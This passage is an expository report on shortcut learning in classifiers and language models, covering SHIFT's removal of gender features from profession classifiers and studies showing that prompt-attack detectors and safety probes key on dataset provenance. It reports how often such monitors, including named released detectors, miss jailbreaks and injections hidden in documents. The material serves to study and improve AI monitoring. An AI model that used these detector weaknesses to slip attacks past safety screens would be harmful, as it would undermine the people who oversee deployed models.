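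Retraining was the main alternative. When the team added training examples with names shifted onto the wrong descriptions, the model followed the name on 11% of the 951 questions, compared with 59% for the version trained without them. Examples that replaced the names with neutral strings hardly helped. But the retrained model still used the names. When the researchers blocked its access to the descriptions, it followed the name 56 to 58% of the time. The training had taught the model to give the descriptions more weight, which helps in practice but leaves the shortcut available if the descriptions are weak or missing.

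All of this comes from one architecture and synthetic questions. Laya's input format also marks where each name begins and ends. In a film review, a developer would first have to find the names, and could then replace them with a placeholder before classification. Swapping names and counting how many verdicts change takes much less work than patching, provided somebody already suspects that the classifier relies on names.

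### Late attention in larger models

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, report a finding closer to the original result. They studied six open language models on prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", which the models often completed with "bird". The models scored the right answer higher than a wrong one on only 45 to 58% of negated prompts, which is about chance. Yet adding the negation shifted their scores in the right direction at least 95% of the time. The models were processing the "not", but attention in late layers outweighed its effect by promoting words that usually go with the rest of the prompt.

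From a chosen layer onwards, the researchers let each token attend only to itself and the first token, so the heads could no longer bring in information from the rest of the prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the best layer for each model was chosen using the same 648 pairs of prompts. Since the intervention restricted attention in every later layer, it supports the idea that late attention carries shortcuts in larger models but doesn't show that a few heads are enough.

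Neither of these studies repeats the actor experiment, and none of the later papers listed under Leon Eshuijs in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-technology research, returns to it. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment for shortcuts based on response length and sentiment polarity, but the planted cue was actors' names.

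In one of their own experiments, models rated Yelp customer reviews from 1 to 5. In three of five models, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference between a high and a low rating. In Llama-3.1-8B it recovered only part of the difference, and in Gemma-3-12B almost none. Some models far larger than GPT-2 therefore contain small circuits for judging sentiment, but researchers cannot count on finding one.

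### Searching without a suspect

The actor experiment does not show that circuit analysis would have found the names if nobody had known about them. *UNMASK* tries to find unknown shortcuts without looking inside the network. A language model proposes surface patterns that might be shortcuts, and statistical tests keep those that correlate with a label. A second language model then edits each remaining pattern out of real examples to test whether the classifier's answer changes.

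On IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, the method tested eight features in one classifier and found that the classifier exploited none of them. All eight were sentiment words, so the result is little evidence about whether the classifier relies on names. The search would also have difficulty finding a rare name, because it draws its candidates from 5,000 examples, and a name that appears in 0.3% of reviews would be in about 15 of them.

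The search did find identity features in a different task, which used CivilComments, a collection of online comments that people have labelled as toxic or not. Six of the ten patterns it selected contained words for demographic groups, although it had no access to the dataset's demographic labels. Editing the patterns out changed the predictions of both classifiers tested. These edits often removed several patterns at once, so they can overstate the effect of any one pattern. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still affected the first classifier, BERT.

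## An occupation classifier that reads gender

Researchers can also search for unknown shortcuts by listing the internal features that drive a network's answers and having a person decide which are irrelevant to the task. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried this on classifiers that were meant to recognise people's professions but relied on gender. The team built the classifiers for research and chose training data that would teach them the shortcut.

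### Biographies in which gender gives away the job

The data came from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies with labels for profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could have labeled every biography in it correctly using only pronouns. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so gender was useless for predicting profession.

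Marks and colleagues started from two released language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, which have roughly 70 million and 2 billion parameters. They kept the models' weights fixed and trained a linear classifier on the activations. For Pythia, they averaged the second-to-last layer's activations over all the tokens in a biography.

On the balanced test set, the Pythia classifier named the right profession 61.9% of the time. Its answers matched the person's gender ("professor" for a man, "nurse" for a woman) 87.4% of the time, compared with about half the time for a classifier that ignored gender. These two figures imply an accuracy of 61.9 + 87.4 − 50 = 99.3% on biographies that fit the training pattern (male professors and female nurses) and 61.9 − 87.4 + 50 = 24.5% on those that broke it (female professors and male nurses).

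Marks and colleagues argue that an unintended signal is a problem because nobody intended the classifier to use it, however well it predicts. They reject defining a shortcut as a feature that stops predicting the label after deployment. Gender might only partly fit that definition, since most nurses are women and gender would keep some of its predictive value in ordinary use. Their argument seems right for a profession classifier, because a misclassified female professor has reason to complain even if the classifier is accurate on average.

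### Features as the parts of a circuit

Because single neurons are so hard to interpret, Marks and colleagues built their circuits from SAE features. They had an SAE for every attention layer, every MLP layer and the residual stream after each layer. For Pythia they had another for the embeddings, which represent each token before the first layer. In symbols, an SAE rewrites an activation x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

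Here f₁ is the strength of the first feature, v₁ is its direction, b is a constant and ε is the part of the activation the SAE did not reconstruct. Because the sum includes ε, it equals the original activation exactly, so the researchers could treat the features as parts of the network without changing its output. Marks and colleagues found that ε made up 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations in the Pythia SAEs.

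They then estimated each feature's indirect effect, which is how much a metric m changes when the feature's strength a becomes zero:

IE = m(a set to 0) − m(a unchanged)

For the biographies, m can be the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. A positive effect then means the classifier does worse without the feature. The same approach works for activation patching when researchers have pairs of inputs.

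Calculating this exactly would take a separate run for each of many thousands of features. The cheap alternative uses the gradient of m, which is the rate at which m changes as a changes. One backward run through the network gives the gradients for all the features, and each effect is then roughly

IE ≈ gradient × (0 − a)

This estimate can be badly wrong if the classifier is already confident. Suppose a feature has strength a = 4 and the correct label leads by 2a − 2 = 6 logits. Removing the feature would change the lead to −2, which would flip the answer and raise m by 2.12. But at a = 4 the probability is so close to 1 that m hardly changes with a, and the formula gives an effect of only 0.02. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, averaging the gradient over ten evenly spaced strengths between zero and a. In this example, that method gives 2.48, which is too high but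 much closer to 2.12.

The researchers score connections with the same kind of estimate. For a connection from an earlier feature u to a later feature d, they multiply the gradient of m with respect to d, the gradient of d with respect to u, and the change in u. If u and d are in the residual stream at neighbouring layers, u also influences d through the attention and MLP layers between them. Those routes have their own connections, so the researchers subtract their effects to avoid counting them twice.

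Finally, Marks and colleagues added up each feature's effects over all the tokens in a biography, averaged over biographies, and kept the features and connections above a threshold. This left 67 features in Pythia's circuit and 46 in Gemma's. They found that many of Pythia's features detected gendered pronouns or names. A few detected evidence about the profession, such as words related to nursing or passages about science and academia.

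The features were also easier to interpret than neurons. Volunteers from a machine learning community gave the top features in the biographies circuit an average interpretability rating of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the top neurons.

### Removing what a person judges irrelevant

The repair is called SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. A person inspects every feature in the circuit and marks those irrelevant to the task, and the researchers set the marked features to zero whenever the classifier runs. They can then retrain the linear classifier on the same biased biographies, with those features still set to zero. SHIFT uses only the list of features, though the connections between them may help a person understand a feature.

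Marks and colleagues marked 55 of Pythia's 67 features and 43 of Gemma's 46 as irrelevant. One feature they removed from Pythia responded to words about women in women's biographies and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. One they kept responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

The table gives Marks and colleagues' results on the balanced test set, in percent. "Worst" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

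| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Concept probe | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
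| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, even though SHIFT used no balanced data. This is strong evidence that the original classifiers relied on the removed features and that the models contained enough other information about profession to make those features unnecessary.

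Gemma's worst-group accuracy was 50% before retraining, but gender was no longer the reason. By the arithmetic above, its accuracy was 77.5% on biographies that fit the training pattern and 74.5% on those that broke it. The group at 50% must have been one of the two that broke the pattern, which puts the other at 99%. The classifier had probably begun to favour one profession for both men and women, and retraining corrected this.

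The random control is weaker than it looks because few SAE features are active on any given token, so most randomly chosen ones would have been near zero in these biographies anyway. Random features that were active in the biographies would have made a fairer comparison.

The team first tried to apply SHIFT to neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. For the neuron row, they instead used the balanced test data, which SHIFT did not have, to choose the neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing these neurons helped Pythia somewhat but made Gemma worse, because they also carried evidence about profession.

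The concept probe is a simpler alternative to SHIFT. Marks and colleagues chose 20 keywords to represent the evidence the classifier was meant to use, including "hospital", "surgery", "tenure" and "dissertation". They measured how similar each biography's activations were to those for each keyword, and trained a classifier on the 20 similarities alone. That classifier is trained with the restriction already in place, so the fair comparison is with SHIFT after retraining, which did better on both models. But on Gemma, SHIFT's profession accuracy was only about 5 percentage points higher, and the concept probe doesn't require an SAE or inspecting features.

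### Who decides what is irrelevant

The researchers, who knew the task, judged the features themselves using a website that shows the text that most activates each feature and the words it promotes. As a check, they also selected the same number of features automatically, using the gender labels in the balanced data. The two methods worked about equally well. On Pythia, both reached 88.5% profession accuracy, but the automatic selection had a lower worst-group accuracy, 62.9%. On Gemma, the automatic selection did better than the human one, with 80.8% against 76.0%.

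These judgements were easy, however, because a feature for "she" clearly has nothing to do with whether someone is a nurse. A feature for childcare or maternity wards would be harder to judge, because it could be real evidence of nursing and also more common in women's biographies. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labels may vary between annotators and tasks.

SHIFT also offers no good option if one feature combines gender with profession. Suppose a feature responds to women who work in hospitals. Removing it discards evidence about the job, but keeping it preserves some of the bias. Retraining can make up for the removal only if other features carry the same evidence about the job. SAEs reduce such mixing but do not rule it out. Gender and nursing are correlated in ordinary text, and *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that correlated features break narrow SAEs (those with relatively few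 features). ε cannot be inspected either, so any gender information in it would survive the repair.

Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works even when the analyst does not know the unintended signal in advance. This is true in principle, because the analyst only has to recognise an irrelevant feature when it appears on the list. Someone who had never thought about gender would probably have noticed dozens of features for pronouns and women's names. But the researchers had planted the shortcut and knew what to look for, so the experiment does not test whether an unsuspecting analyst would find a subtler one.

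The method uses information from outside the biased training set. The SAEs learned from large collections of general text, in which male nurses and female professors appear, and the examples used to interpret the features came from such text too. This may have helped the SAEs represent gender and profession separately. In a specialised field where two signals almost always occur together, general text might not help.

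The concept probe doesn't require anyone to suspect the shortcut either, since its keywords describe only the intended evidence. But it doesn't reveal what the original classifier was using.

### Deleting the words instead

A post on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that the task is too easy to validate the method. Its main experiment deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training biographies and trained a linear classifier on Pythia's layer 1. The classifier reached 93.7% profession accuracy on the balanced set and 89.2% in the worst group, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining.

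That comparison depends on the layer. At layer 4, which the original experiment used, word deletion reached only 86.5%, so SHIFT was about 7 points better when both used that layer. But a developer could use layer 1 and get a classifier as accurate as SHIFT's without training any SAEs. The post also reports that a classifier trained only on another model's embeddings reached 92.7% after the same deletions. Embeddings represent each token separately, so distinguishing these nurses from these professors hardly requires a language model.

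The post then repeated SHIFT on Pythia, removing only some of the 55 features. Removing just the ten from the embeddings gave 85.6% profession accuracy and 72.3% in the worst group, close to the 88.5% and 76.0% from removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. On this task, then, most of SHIFT's benefit is available from features that respond to particular words. Removing the 45 deeper features alone did raise profession accuracy from the original classifier's 61.9%, but many of them may detect the same words at a later stage.

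SHIFT may have worked here because it amounted to deleting gendered words, and if so, it could fail wherever deletion fails. If it is instead a general way to remove a concept, it should also work on shortcuts that no list of words can capture. Only a test on a task where word deletion fails can show which explanation is right. SHIFT's remaining advantage over word deletion is that nobody has to know in advance which words to delete.

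### Replacing the human judge

Reading features by hand takes time, so Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. For each feature, they gave Claude five passages that activated the feature and the five tokens it most promoted, and Claude scored the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. They then removed influential features that Claude had judged unrelated to the profession.

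The judge agreed moderately with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The team had refined the prompt by studying disagreements on 60 hand-labelled examples, so agreement on new features may be lower. The judge also tended to give a score of 0 to features that were related to a concept. This error is harmful in SHIFT, because a profession feature wrongly scored as unrelated would be removed.

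Karvonen and colleagues also tried a version without a judge. They trained a probe to predict gender and removed the features that contributed most to its predictions. This takes seconds, but it needs gender labels, so someone must already have identified the shortcut. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) similarly uses the balanced set to choose which features to remove. Automating the choice in these ways gives up SHIFT's main advantage, which is that it needs neither gender labels nor balanced data.

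### A benchmark built on the repair

The automated version became a test of SAEs rather than of classifiers. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of SAE tests, includes it as Spurious Correlation Removal, or SCR. The test uses pairs of labels from Bias in Bios and from Amazon product reviews. It trains a classifier on biased data, removes a fixed number of SAE features linked to the unwanted label, and calculates

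score = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

The three terms are accuracies on balanced data, measured for the classifier after the removal, for the same classifier before it, and for a classifier trained without the bias. A score of 1 means that the removal raised accuracy to the level of the classifier trained without the bias. Researchers use the measure to compare SAE designs, as *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does for combinations of several SAEs.

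On the results of Marks and colleagues, SHIFT without retraining would score 0.86 on Pythia but only 0.30 on Gemma, although it brought gender accuracy close to 50% in both. The formula's weakness is that it measures recovered accuracy, so the score drops whenever SHIFT makes the classifier worse at predicting profession, even if retraining can easily repair the damage.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found more serious problems. One test used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so Chanin could construct a perfect SAE, whose features exactly matched 4,096 of them. With ten features removed, SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 removed, the correlation between the score and the SAEs' true quality was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. This may be because a good SAE stores the unwanted concept in one or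 two features, and removing hundreds more can only destroy other information.

Scores on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, were also unreliable. When 500 features were removed, SCR fell as SAEs received more training. When the usual ten were removed, it fell for two of the four SAEs tested. Karvonen and colleagues had used improvement during training as evidence that the measure worked, and in their tests the score did rise on average. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR.

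A high SCR score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE would separate a shortcut from the intended signal in another classifier. The finding that the biography classifiers relied on gender is unaffected, because it rests on the balanced test set and on the effect of removing particular features.

### A cheaper search for the features

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeats the biographies task with a simpler way of finding influential features. The method, CircuitLasso, fits a linear model that predicts the label from the SAE features at one layer, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The researchers then examine the features with the largest weights, pick out by hand those related to gender, and remove them as in SHIFT.

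On Gemma-2-9B, a model with about 9 billion parameters, CircuitLasso's search took 107 seconds and SHIFT's took 908. A person then has to read about 60 features for CircuitLasso or 70 for SHIFT. That reading is not included in these times and would probably take much longer than the computation. The table shows the accuracies on this model, in percent.

| Method on Gemma-2-9B | Profession | Worst group |
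|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 70.8 | 23.4 |
| Concept probe | 94.7 | 91.5 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 96.0 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso and retraining | 96.9 | 91.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.7 | 90.5 |

The differences among the repaired classifiers are small, and Yin and colleagues claim an advantage in speed rather than accuracy. CircuitLasso succeeded with features from a single layer, which is further evidence that this repair does not need a full circuit, with connections traced from layer to layer. The simpler concept probe tied for the best worst-group accuracy.

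## Prompt-attack detectors that recognise the source dataset

Researchers planted the shortcut in the biography classifiers on purpose, but developers can introduce one by accident when they combine datasets to train a prompt-attack detector. These detectors screen the text that reaches a language model for requests for dangerous help, attempts to extract secrets, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in an email or document that an AI assistant will read).

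Developers usually train prompt-attack detectors on a pool of public datasets, many of which contain only attacks or only harmless text. For example, AdvBench consists of harmful requests and the Enron corpus of office emails. A detector can classify both correctly by using formatting or phrasing that identifies the dataset (a provenance feature), without detecting whether a prompt is malicious.

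Max Fomin of Zenity, a security company, measured the effect in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two datasets that shared a format, which left six with only malicious prompts, five with only harmless prompts and six with both. Fomin then trained linear probes (logistic regressions) as detectors on the activations of four language models at the end of the user's message.

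### Holding out a whole dataset

Fomin scored the probes by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If a probe gives two malicious prompts scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.6 and 0.1, the malicious prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold the developer sets for an alarm.

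In ordinary cross-validation, the researcher shuffles the whole pool, divides it into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. The training data then contains many prompts from the same dataset as each test prompt. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO) prevents this by training on every dataset but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset.

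For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 under LODO. The probe therefore misranked 0.4% of pairs of one attack and one benign prompt in cross-validation, and 8.8% under LODO. The AUC was 0.997 on the official test sets for six of the datasets, so a conventional test would not have revealed the problem. The other models had gaps that were nearly as large or larger.

| Model | Cross-validation AUC | LODO AUC | Reported gap (points) |
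|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Single-class datasets do not explain all of the accuracy loss under LODO. Accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five of the mixed datasets, where recognising the dataset does not determine the label. Among the mixed datasets, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on jayavibhav but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on SafeGuard.

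Mixed datasets can contain narrower regularities, such as templates that recur in both the training and test sets of a random split. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), for example, reports a detector that scored 100% on a random split and 75.5% on a test made up mostly of attack types absent from the training data. In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt.

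A score can drop under LODO for reasons other than a shortcut. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. That could lower LODO scores even if no dataset could be recognised by its formatting.

Pooling scores across datasets may also explain some of the gap. AUC requires both classes, so it is undefined for a dataset with only malicious prompts, and Fomin had to combine the scores from all the held-out datasets. But a different probe scored each dataset, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. A malicious prompt can rank below a harmless one merely because different probes scored them.

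Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, describe running LODO on every release of their detector, along with a test of whether its score just tracks prompt length. Their main results still come from a random split, on which the detector's F1 is about 98.6%.

### The retention score

To find out which features tie a probe to particular datasets, Fomin also trained probes on SAE features. Such a probe computes

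score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

where z₁ is the strength of the first feature, w₁ is its coefficient and b is a constant. Suppose one feature responds to email headers. If only the Enron corpus links email headers with the harmless label, a probe trained without Enron has little reason to give that feature a negative coefficient. A feature for something that attacks in many datasets have in common should keep roughly the same coefficient whichever dataset is missing. The ratio of the two coefficients measures this, and the retention score is the smallest ratio over all the datasets:

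r = minimum over datasets i of (w without i) / (w with all datasets)

Here is an invented example with three datasets, A, B and C.

| Feature | Full coefficient | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email headers | −2.0 | −1.9 | −2.1 | −0.2 | 0.10 |
| Dangerous substances | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.80 |
| Role-play | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.50 |

The email feature loses 90% of its coefficient without dataset C. The score uses the minimum ratio because the average, 0.70, would make the feature look fairly stable. A negative score means the coefficient changes sign. In the example, role-play counts as a sign of malice only when B is in the training data.

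Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it is 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

Fomin then groups the shortcuts by the ratio of how often each one is active on malicious prompts to how often it is active on harmless ones. A pure dataset shortcut has a ratio below 1.5 and mainly identifies the dataset, for instance by its email formatting. A context-dependent shortcut has a higher ratio, so it looks like real evidence of an attack, but its coefficient depends on a particular dataset. One of these kept only 3% of its coefficient when the jayavibhav dataset was left out.

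Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were pure and six were context-dependent. Comparing activity rates alone would not have revealed those six. But if the threshold were 2 instead of 1.5, only one shortcut would be context-dependent. The ratio is also one-sided, so a feature that is active almost only on harmless prompts counts as pure, however well it separates the classes.

A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut in the sense used in this report. Mosscap is the only large dataset in the pool that covers attempts to extract a password. If it were removed, a feature that correctly detects such attempts could lose its coefficient because it would not help classify the remaining training data. Mosscap accounted for six of Llama's 14 shortcuts, more than any other dataset.

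The score is correlational evidence about a probe. It compares probes trained on different data, and a feature's coefficient can shrink because the probe relies on a correlated feature instead. The procedure does not trace a circuit, since it neither changes activations inside the language model nor follows a signal through the model's heads and layers.

### Removing the dataset signal

The activations contain information about which dataset a prompt came from. A linear classifier trained to identify the source dataset was right 96.6% of the time with SAE features and 89.1% with raw activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing. These results don't show whether the malicious-prompt probe relies on that information.

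When Fomin removed the 14 shortcuts from Llama's SAE probe, the probe's average AUC on the mixed datasets fell only from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features made up for the loss, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The test was narrow, though, because the SAE has 131,072 features and many others could identify a dataset. Similarly, the VPN classifier kept working after researchers changed its three most informative bytes.

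A broader attempt removed whole directions from the raw activations. Fomin took the classifier that names the dataset and extracted the 16 directions that best separate the 17 datasets. If u is one of these directions, with length 1, removing it from an activation h gives

h − (h · u)u

Fomin did this for all 16 directions and trained the malicious-prompt probe on what was left. The probe's performance on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, though it should have risen if the directions had carried only provenance. In ten control runs, removing 16 random directions changed performance by only 0.02 points on average. Changes on individual datasets were much larger. Detection rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a collection of injections in emails, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, where the injections are in the output of software tools.

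Fomin attributes this to overlap between the directions that identify datasets and those that identify attacks. The 16 directions held 9.2% of the malicious-prompt probe's weight, compared with the 0.4% expected by chance. Some overlap was inevitable with this pool, because every AdvBench prompt asks for something harmful and no prompt in Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, does. A dataset classifier will therefore use harmfulness to tell the two datasets apart, and removing the classifier's directions discards part of the intended signal.

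Fomin tried six other repairs, including domain-adversarial training and reweighting. Domain-adversarial training adds a second classifier that predicts which dataset a prompt came from, and trains the detector's internal features to make that prediction fail. Reweighting gives more influence to prompts from small datasets or rare attack categories.

| Repair | Change under LODO (points) |
|---|---|
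| Domain-adversarial training | +0.4 |
| Removing 16 dataset directions | −1.75 |
| Weighting by inverse dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by its square root | −0.5 |
| Balancing attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balancing classes within datasets | 0.0 |
| Removing 22 SAE shortcuts (Gemma) | +0.7 |

These appear to be changes in accuracy, so they are not directly comparable with the gaps in AUC, but all are small. The most successful repair resembles SHIFT, except that a formula rather than a person chose the features.

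Fomin also uses retention to explain individual verdicts. A feature's contribution to the score is its strength times its coefficient. Multiplying this by the feature's retention, r, moves dataset shortcuts down the ranking of features, and it changed the top 20 for 98% of the prompts tested. The verdict stays the same, however, so the new ranking can hide the features that produced it. If a shortcut made the detector block a harmless email, someone trying to find out why needs to see that shortcut.

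### Rewording the prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one malicious and one harmless dataset. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. But a Llama-3.1-8B probe that scored 99.5% on such prompts detected only 29% of the harmful requests in another dataset, HarmBench, and 42% of those in AdvBench. A simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases scored above 95% on most of the original dataset pairs, so doing well on them hardly required a language model.

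The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar. The probes still called 63% to 92% of these prompts malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly, so the phrasing clearly mattered a lot. But the edited prompts were probably close copies of malicious prompts in the training data, which would have made them unusually hard to classify.

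When Wang and colleagues asked the language models whether prompts were safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on the four datasets tested. So the models could recognise harm, but the probes had not learned to extract that information from the activations.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, combined the two approaches. They appended a short instruction asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and trained the probe on the activations at the end of that instruction. Under LODO, this raised the average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B. Asking the model to choose between meaningless labels "A" and "B" gave similar gains, so the format of the request affected AUC more than its content did.

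They do not claim to have closed the gap. When false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless prompts, the improved Llama probe detected 94% of AdvBench but only about 31% of the attacks in three other datasets.

### Were sparse autoencoders needed?

SAE features made Fomin's probe easier to inspect but reduced its performance on Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUC under LODO was 0.838 with SAE features and 0.912 with raw activations. The difference in layers between the two probes doesn't explain this gap, because raw activations from the SAE's layer did slightly better than those from the layer used in the main comparison. The SAE probe's accuracy was 7.3 points lower, and a single large dataset accounted for 5.3 of those points.

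On Gemma-3-27B the order was reversed, with the SAE probe at 76.2% accuracy and the raw probe at 68.3%. But the raw probe's AUC was 0.920, so its low accuracy may be due more to a badly placed threshold than to poor ranking.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks, mainly using Gemma-2-9B. SAE probes beat the best ordinary method on 2.2% of the tasks. They showed no consistent advantage when training data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, although the team had expected them to help in those conditions. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, plain logistic regression generally did better than SAE probes.

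One of those tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. The feature was relevant to the task but narrower than its name suggested, so a person looking for irrelevant features would have had no reason to remove it.

SAE features did reveal flaws in two of the datasets. In one, which contained human and ChatGPT text, a punctuation feature separated the classes with an AUC of 0.82 because ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop. In the other, a standard grammar test, a feature for ungrammatical text often did not match the labels, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong.

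Simple baselines revealed the same flaws. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran the logistic regression for the first task over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. On the grammar task, logistic regression flagged many of the same mislabelled sentences. But the team ran these checks only after finding the problems with the SAE, so the flaws might have gone unnoticed with the baselines alone.

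In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar shortcut when they trained probes to detect harmful intent. Their harmful prompts came from HarmBench and their harmless ones from a dataset called Alpaca. A feature for question marks separated the two well, because Alpaca contained questions and HarmBench contained only instructions. The team doubted that ordinary probes would have led them to this, but acknowledged that Kantamneni and colleagues had used a simpler method.

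The team removed the formatting differences before the main comparison. An ordinary probe then reached an AUC of about 0.999 on new datasets and new jailbreaks, while probes that used a few SAE features did worse. The ordinary probe lost 0.04 to 0.05 of AUC on the new data when it used the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so the SAE was missing some of the relevant information. Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

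The near-perfect score is hard to reconcile with Fomin's results unless the training data explains the difference. Smith and colleagues included harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, and harmful text with a harmless task attached, such as counting the words in the text. These examples weaken the link between a prompt's appearance and its label. Careful training data may therefore succeed where Fomin's repairs failed, although the DeepMind test used far fewer sources.

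Marks, who co-led the work on SHIFT, objected that this kind of comparison provides little evidence about SAEs. Even a perfect SAE might not give probes that generalise better, because limiting a probe to a few features does not identify which ones are spurious. A fairer test, in this view, would let a person use the features' meanings to decide which to keep. None of the comparisons above fully tests this. They provide evidence against SAE probes as better detectors, but SAEs still have a more modest use as one way to notice flaws in a dataset.

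### How released detectors compare

Fomin also ran several released detectors on the pool. The table shows what percentage of each attack type they detected and what percentage of harmless prompts they flagged. The probe's results are for Llama-3.1-8B under LODO, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Injections in documents | Secret extraction | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
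| PromptGuard 2 (Meta) | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 100.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.0 | 73.6 | 8.0 | 100.0 | 4.2 |
| Deepset v2 | 99.8 | 96.6 | over 99.9 | 100.0 | 82.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 85.8 | 60.0 | 7.1 | 31.8 | 4.4 |
| Fomin's probe | 69.7 | 71.2 | 66.7 | 79.2 | 6.8 |

The comparison is fairer at equal false-alarm rates. With its threshold raised to match Llama Guard's rate of 3.0%, the probe detected 60.4% of the injections in documents, more than twice Llama Guard's share, but only 63.9% of the harmful requests. At PromptGuard's rate of 0.4%, the probe detected 20.5% of the injections, compared with PromptGuard's 37.3%. Fomin claims in the summary that the probe detects more injections than both other detectors at matched rates, which is wrong for PromptGuard.

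The probe is a research model. Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside* describes it as one part of a larger detection system, because it raises too many false alarms to work alone. At a rate of 6.8%, 100,000 harmless prompts would trigger 6,800 false alarms. Anthropic and Google use similar probes to protect deployed models, according to the same post, but Fomin did not test those probes.

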